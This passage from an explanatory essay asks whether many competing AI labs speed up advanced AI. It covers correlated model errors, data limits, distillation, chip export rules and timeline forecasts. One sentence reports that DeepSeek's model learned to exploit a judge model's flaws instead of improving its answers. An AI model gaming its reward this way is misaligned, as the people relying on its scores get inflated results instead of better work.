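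People carry knowledge between labs as well. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Epoch AI describes researchers moving from large labs to smaller ones, such as from OpenAI to Mistral AI in France, and from smaller labs to large ones. The labs with the most computing power often hire researchers away from rivals by offering very high pay. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. These moves make it harder for a lab to keep a method to itself for long, though there are no good counts of them.

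*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

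Models in the first set were more alike if they came from the same developer, but accuracy had a larger effect. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same answer on about 60% of the questions both get wrong. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only another two percentage points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. According to the paper, even using a different architecture, such as Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, may not be enough to make models more diverse.

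Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when many companies use language models to choose applicants for interviews. Each company interviewed its top 25%. When 20 companies each used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the companies had chosen independently. By the at-least-one formula, the 20 companies gave applicants about the same chance of an interview as five or six independent ones. Some of this overlap in rejections is legitimate, because a weak application should do badly everywhere.

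More recent models do differ, though. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. Two models share many patterns if their texts take up much less space compressed together than separately. They also checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten other benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. The least similar pairs still shared more errors than expected by chance, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

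These studies measure mistakes in answers, not delays in projects. Two labs can train models with nearly the same weaknesses and finish a year apart because one has more chips. Some agreement may also come from test questions whose official answer is wrong, since accurate models would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. The studies therefore don't provide a value for ρ. They do show that a model coming from a new company is poor evidence that it was built with a new method, and that the models closest to the frontier, which matter most for the first success, are probably the most alike.

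### Labs that try something else

A few newer companies have raised large sums to work on different methods. SSI, which says that safe superintelligence will be its only product, raised $1 billion in September 2024 and $2 billion in April 2025. Sutskever told Hu and Tong only that SSI was working on an alternative to scaling up pretraining. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, started AMI Labs to develop "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves instead of predicting text. The company raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

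Neither company had released a general-purpose model when it raised this money, so the funding reflects investors' hopes, not how close either company is to the frontier. The amounts are also small for a leading lab. Anthropic's agreement with Nscale alone is worth 15 times SSI's $3 billion.

One lab trying an unlikely alternative can help more than several extra labs that use the usual method. In an earlier example, labs shared a method with a 30% risk of never reaching the milestone, so their joint chance could not exceed 70%. Adding one lab with an unrelated method that has a 10% chance of working raises this limit to 73%. The gain is small, but ten more labs with the shared method would not raise the limit at all. If the shared method works, the lab with the unrelated method will probably make no difference to the date.

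Labs with little computing power may have more reason to take such risks. Epoch AI suggests that the largest labs prefer tested recipes because a failed experiment costs them much more. This preference adds to the pressure towards similar projects in Dasgupta and Maskin's model. But Epoch AI doubts that smaller labs will innovate faster overall, because testing whether a method works at large scale takes a lot of computing power.

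### Running out of text

All the labs also train their models on the same public text, mostly from the web. In 2022, Epoch AI's researchers predicted that labs would run out of high-quality text before 2026. They revised this in 2024, after other studies showed that carefully filtered web pages make good training data and that models can learn from the same text several times. They now estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected labs to use it all up between 2026 and 2032.

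The revision moved the date by up to several years, so this limit is a poor basis for a precise forecast. But whenever it comes, labs whose training runs grow at similar rates will reach it at about the same time. Orion already had a narrower version of the problem, since it was weak at coding partly because it lacked code to train on.

Labs have several other sources of data, and they differ in how far rivals share them.

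| Source | Common or private | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Common | The amount people have written |
| Text bought from publishers | Private if the contract is exclusive | Price |
| Answers and labels from hired experts | Private, but rivals can hire similar experts | Cost and speed |
| Synthetic data | Private | Keeping it varied and accurate |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Private unless bought from a common supplier | Tasks need a reliable way to score results |
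| Outputs of a rival's model | Depends on the rival | The rival can block access |

Synthetic data is computer-generated material, such as text written by another model. An investor told Bloomberg that producing enough of it is easy, but that getting unique, high-quality data without human guidance is hard. A reinforcement-learning environment is a practice task with an automatic score, such as software with a bug and tests that pass once the model fixes the bug. A lab can keep making such tasks without new human text.

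But labs with private data can still face the same limit. DeepSeek could train R1-Zero on mathematics and code because programs can check the answers. For general questions it used another model to judge quality, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. It found that with longer training, its model could learn to exploit the judge's flaws instead of giving better answers. If a milestone depends on work that is hard to score, such as choosing a promising research question, every lab faces this problem, however many training environments it owns.

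### The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

Limits on the last source in the table, rivals' outputs, reportedly contributed to a delay in China in late 2026. Reuters reported on 26 November that GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from Z.AI (also called Zhipu), had been planned for that month but was behind schedule. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to American labs' safeguards against distillation. Z.AI still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but this person thought that new American limits on computing power could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Three days before the report, Z.AI had released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

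The safeguards slowed Moonshot AI in Beijing too. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Z.AI and Alibaba. OpenAI made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. A person told Reuters that as training data from those two companies' models became harder to obtain, Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. In July, Moonshot had denied that distillation explained the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credited original changes to the architecture.

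Moonshot's larger worry was computing power. It rents most of what it needs for training and prefers providers abroad. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 that July, so the usual interval between releases is six months. It expected that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all access to overseas computing, a slippage factor of at least 2. One person estimated that Kimi K4 could come out around the middle of 2027. Moonshot was looking for capacity in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. The Information reported that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

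The American rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it, said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits on chip exports. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Reuters put the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, less than 1% of the capacity of Google's New Albany campus in June 2025. Capacity in linked data centres counts together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading the chips over several sites.

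Operators that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, and the bureau will decide case by case. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. According to the Financial Times, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to the four Southeast Asian countries.

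In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that safeguards against distillation would sooner affect the later training behind intermediate releases, while limits on remote computing would mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Paul Triolo, a consultant, said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while other Chinese developers combine Nvidia and domestic hardware. Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei, but he said that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training.

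Chinese labs therefore share these delays, although not equally, and American labs don't have them. Since the leading American labs were already ahead, delays at Moonshot or Z.AI probably make little difference to when the first lab worldwide succeeds. They would matter more if American labs slowed down and forecasters expected Chinese labs to take the lead.

The delays are still partly predictions. Reuters relied on unnamed people. Moonshot's 12-month interval assumes a complete loss of overseas access, so licences or new suppliers could shorten it. Z.AI's missed November date is more certain, but only one person linked it to the safeguards.

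### Learning from a rival's outputs

Distillation can save a lot of work. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs, and one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI notes that R1 can be distilled with about 4 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the stock of public text. Its rough guess is that distillation lets a lab reach a similar range of abilities with several times less computing power.

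It says this is probably not enough for a lab with a tenth of the leaders' computing power. The leaders can keep their best models to themselves, and the smaller lab probably still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning. More importantly for a race, copying mainly helps a lab catch up. To overtake the leader, a lab has to discover something new or obtain more computing power.

A lab that learns from a rival's outputs does not make an independent attempt. Suppose that the leading lab has a 30% chance of reaching a milestone within 24 months. A second, independent lab with the same chance would raise the probability of at least one success to 51%. If the second lab can only match the leader eight months after each release, the probability stays at 30%. If the leader takes 36 months instead of 24, every such follower takes 44 instead of 32, even if there are ten of them.

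Most real labs fall between these cases. A lab may use a rival's outputs for some of its training and still design its own architecture, as Moonshot says it did for Kimi K3. That lab might then overtake the leader in a later stage, and copying could make the first success come earlier, as in the earlier example of two labs with different strengths.

The best test of independence is how much a lab slows down when it loses access to its rivals' models. If the account of Z.AI's late model is right, Z.AI still needed that access. Moonshot could replace Anthropic's and OpenAI's outputs with Google's and Meta's, so it depended more on the leading American labs as a group than on any one of them.

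## How forecasters have treated the number of labs

Prominent forecasts of advanced AI rarely use the number of labs as an input. Most estimate when the leading lab, or anyone, will succeed, and many extrapolate from the best existing models, so they already include most of the benefit of competition. Subtracting more time because many labs are competing would count that benefit twice. A forecast based on one lab's plan doesn't include the benefit of competition.

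### The leading company in AI 2027

Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch published AI 2027's timelines forecast in April 2025. They asked when the leading AGI company would have a superhuman coder. By their definition, the company has one when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Lifland's median date was 2030, Jurkovic's 2028 and FutureSearch's 2033.

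The forecast doesn't depend on which company leads. The accompanying scenario, *AI 2027*, calls the leader OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, and puts its rivals three to nine months behind. If the leader is whichever company is ahead when the milestone arrives, the forecast predicts when the first company will reach it. The assumed lags are close to those calculated earlier for five equal labs with an average gap of three months.

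Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods both start from the best models available. The first extrapolates the time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that a model can complete at a given success rate. The second uses RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. They fitted a curve to the highest RE-Bench score any model had reached by each date, then estimated how long it would take to go from a top score to a superhuman coder. The highest score comes from whichever lab is ahead, so the curve already includes the benefit of having several labs.

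The forecast estimates when the first lab will finish, assuming no catastrophes, slowdowns or major supply disruptions. Competition can't offset these delays because the labs share them. But the forecasters adjusted their final dates for geopolitics and the economy, so those dates may include some shared delays.

### What changed in the 2026 updates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has revised its forecast several times. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier models had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) then moved the dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.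 This is a slightly lower bar than a superhuman coder.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead still forecast for the leading AI company, but their dates now assume that development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". They acknowledged that their earlier documents had implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, although some of the forecasters had been assuming there would be none.

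The new condition rules out government intervention to slow AI down, and presumably voluntary pauses too. It doesn't mention supply disruptions, so it is unclear whether a war that stopped TSMC's factories would count as a technical limit. The model can account for gradual shortages, because trends in computing power are one of its inputs.

The condition matters more now than a similar one did in 2025, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused or postponed training. A forecast of the actual date has to allow for such delays. Lifland also set his own forecast later than the model's, partly because a shortage of data, which would be a delay shared across labs, might hold them back more than the model assumes.

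The update includes a simple version of the forecast that shows where competition enters. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of a company's software engineers. The forecasters assume that uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a constant rate:

months to an automated coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. The formula doesn't include the number of labs, but competition can affect all the measurements that go into it.

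Those measurements are very uncertain. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 roughly a lower bound for the present uplift, which would make the wait about 44 months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for a similar sensitivity in its time-horizon version. Changing one parameter, which controls whether progress on time horizons accelerates, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The first lab probably beats the average one by two to five months, which is a small correction by comparison.

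Kokotajlo and his colleagues also compared events with the AI 2027 scenario and found that progress was about 70 to 90% as fast as predicted. At that pace, each stage would take 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as in the scenario. The leading labs were competing hard throughout, so competition has not kept frontier progress on the scenario's schedule. But that schedule was an outside forecast, not any lab's plan, so the shortfall is a forecasting error and doesn't measure how far the labs fell behind their own plans.

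### Research as a series of trials

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set aside trends in AI capabilities in his 2021 report on "semi-informative priors". He asked how likely AGI is to arrive soon, given how much research has so far failed to produce it. Each increase in research counts as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every failure is evidence that the chance is low. In its simplest form, the rule is:

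chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (1/p₁ + n)

Here p₁ is the chance of success assigned to the first trial, and n is the number of failures so far. If p₁ is 1 in 300 and 700 trials have failed, the next has a 1 in 1,000 chance.

In one version of the model, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. Suppose a new lab raises that total by 10%. That is nearly ten trials, which in this example add about one percentage point to the chance of success. Five smaller labs that together do the same amount of research add as much, and a lab that hires all its staff from rivals adds nothing. Another version counts increases in the computing power used for the largest training run so far, so a new lab contributes only if its training run uses more computing power than any before it.

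The model therefore accounts for the resources that labs add but not for the variety among labs. It also treats all research as equally useful, which is questionable. Many new AI researchers work on scaling up or applying the same few ideas, so their chances of success are correlated. Some insights also depend on earlier ones, and hiring more people does little to speed up insights that must come in order.

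The objection can make a large difference. In Davidson's model, doubling total research gives about 70 trials. If half of the new researchers only repeat others' work, useful research grows by 50%, which gives about 41 trials. The objection is weaker if the ideas needed for AGI already exist and the remaining work is mostly engineering, since extra people and chips help more with engineering than with finding new ideas.

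### Multiplying the necessary steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated a 0.4% chance that AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less will be deployed at scale by 2043. They listed ten steps that all have to happen, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the results.

| Necessary step | Their estimate | Would more competing developers help? |
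|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Yes |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | Yes |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | Partly |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | Yes |
| A massive increase in chips and power | 46% | Little |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | No |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | No |
| No derailment by war | 70% | No |
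| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | No |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | No |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low result, and they consider whether they have overlooked parallel routes to the goal. They answer that their steps are generic. The first step, for example, is met if any lab finds any algorithm that works. However, they assume that AGI will run on ordinary semiconductor chips, and they defend that assumption at length.

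The 60% estimate is the chance that anyone finds the algorithms, so it already accounts for the number of labs. With five independent and equally good labs, it would correspond to a chance of about 17% for each. Treating 60% as each lab's chance would give a 99% chance that at least one succeeds, but this would count the same labs twice.

It is harder to say whether 60% is high enough for a field with many labs. The paper's summary cites promising progress and growing effort but doesn't calculate what extra labs contribute. In any case, extra labs would have a limited effect on the final result. If competition made all three of the steps marked "Yes" certain, the result would rise from 0.4% to only 2.8%. If it also guaranteed low running costs, the result would be 17%. Most of the remaining steps are possible delays that labs would share, so adding labs would not remove them.

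The answer is less convincing if one of the steps is unnecessary. If there were an even chance that the milestone didn't require robots, the 60% for that step would become 80%, and the final result would rise to about 0.5%. Skipping several steps would matter much more. A superhuman coder, for example, needs no robots and no mass deployment, so the 0.4% can't be compared with AI 2027's forecast. The milestone behind the 0.4% is more like the target of 300 million vaccine doses than the target of a first working vaccine.

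### Hofstadter's law

Hofstadter's law is the half-serious rule that everything takes longer than expected, even after allowing for the law itself. Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, applied it to AI 2027 in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He argued that building superintelligence will be extremely complex. The forecasters had divided the work into a fairly simple series of milestones and estimated the difficulty of each, and he thought this would probably miss many complications.

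One of AI 2027's authors partly agreed. He took the law to be basically the planning fallacy, and accepted that the forecast needs correcting to the extent that making it resembles planning. Another reply came from an author whose median date for AGI had moved from about 2060 to about 2031 in three years, so an extra allowance for delay would have made his old forecast even worse. Newman accepted in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* that such rapid progress counts against applying the law, but he still suspected that it had revealed how much work remains, since AI models do much better on benchmarks than in real jobs.

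The objection applies more to the forecast's estimate of the time from a top RE-Bench score to a superhuman coder than to its extrapolation of past scores, because the estimate is much closer to planning. Lifland's median estimates for the seven gaps between that score and a superhuman coder add up to about 43 months of progress at the 2024 pace. If each gap took 50% longer, the total would be about 64 months. Every lab would have to cross the same gaps, so competition would recover only a small part of the extra 21 months.

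Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, had a similar disagreement in a 2023 written discussion. According to Habryka, in *AI Timelines*, Erdil thought Kokotajlo's forecast made very little allowance for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo replied that the law doesn't apply to extrapolated trends. He argued that nobody would halve the slope of Moore's law, the long-running trend of more transistors per chip, to account for the planning fallacy.

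But in the same discussion, Kokotajlo dropped an assumption he had held for three years, that at least one lab would vigorously pursue whatever looked like the fastest route to AGI. He thought that correcting this pushed his forecast back by a few years. He blamed the mistake on the planning fallacy and too much faith in efficient markets. Having many labs doesn't help if all of them hesitate to try an approach.

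### Counting competition twice

Suppose the best model from any lab gains 15 points a year on a hypothetical index, and a milestone lies 30 points above today's best. If the trend continues, the first lab will reach the milestone in 24 months. A forecaster who subtracts five months for competition gets 19 months, which would require the frontier to advance about a quarter faster than before. The past trend already includes the effect of five labs overtaking one another, so the subtraction would make sense only if competition were about to increase, for example because several strong labs were joining the race.

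When a forecast starts from one typical lab's plan, however, it is correct to subtract time for the other labs, because the plan doesn't account for their chances of finishing sooner. In the earlier example of a 24-month plan that takes 36 months, the first of five labs would finish after 31 to 34 months, two to five months sooner.

| Starting point | Does it include the benefit of several labs? | Correction |
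|---|---|---|
| Trend in the best model from any lab | Yes | Add only new shared delays |
| Chance that anyone succeeds by a date | Yes | None for competition |
| One lab's measured progress | Partly | Allow for rivals that may overtake it |
| A typical lab's plan | No | Add slippage, then subtract the first finisher's lead |
| The most ambitious lab's plan | No | Move it towards the other labs' plans first |

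The same mistake is possible with probabilities. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of powerful AI by then at around 6%. If that is the chance that at least one lab will have such AI, it already includes Anthropic's rivals. It would then be a mistake to treat the 6% as Anthropic's own chance and raise it to 27% to account for four equally good, independent rivals.

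The forecast based on coding uplift falls between these cases. Some of its evidence comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The surveys cover only one lab, so they leave out the chance that a rival will overtake Anthropic. But they reflect actual progress, including any delays and anything Anthropic learned from its competitors, so subtracting the full two to five months would probably be too much.

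A forecaster who starts from released models can still subtract a little time to account for unreleased ones. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed 1.2 months in their time-horizon method, with a range of about a week to six months. This adjustment corrects for secrecy, so it would be necessary even with only one lab.
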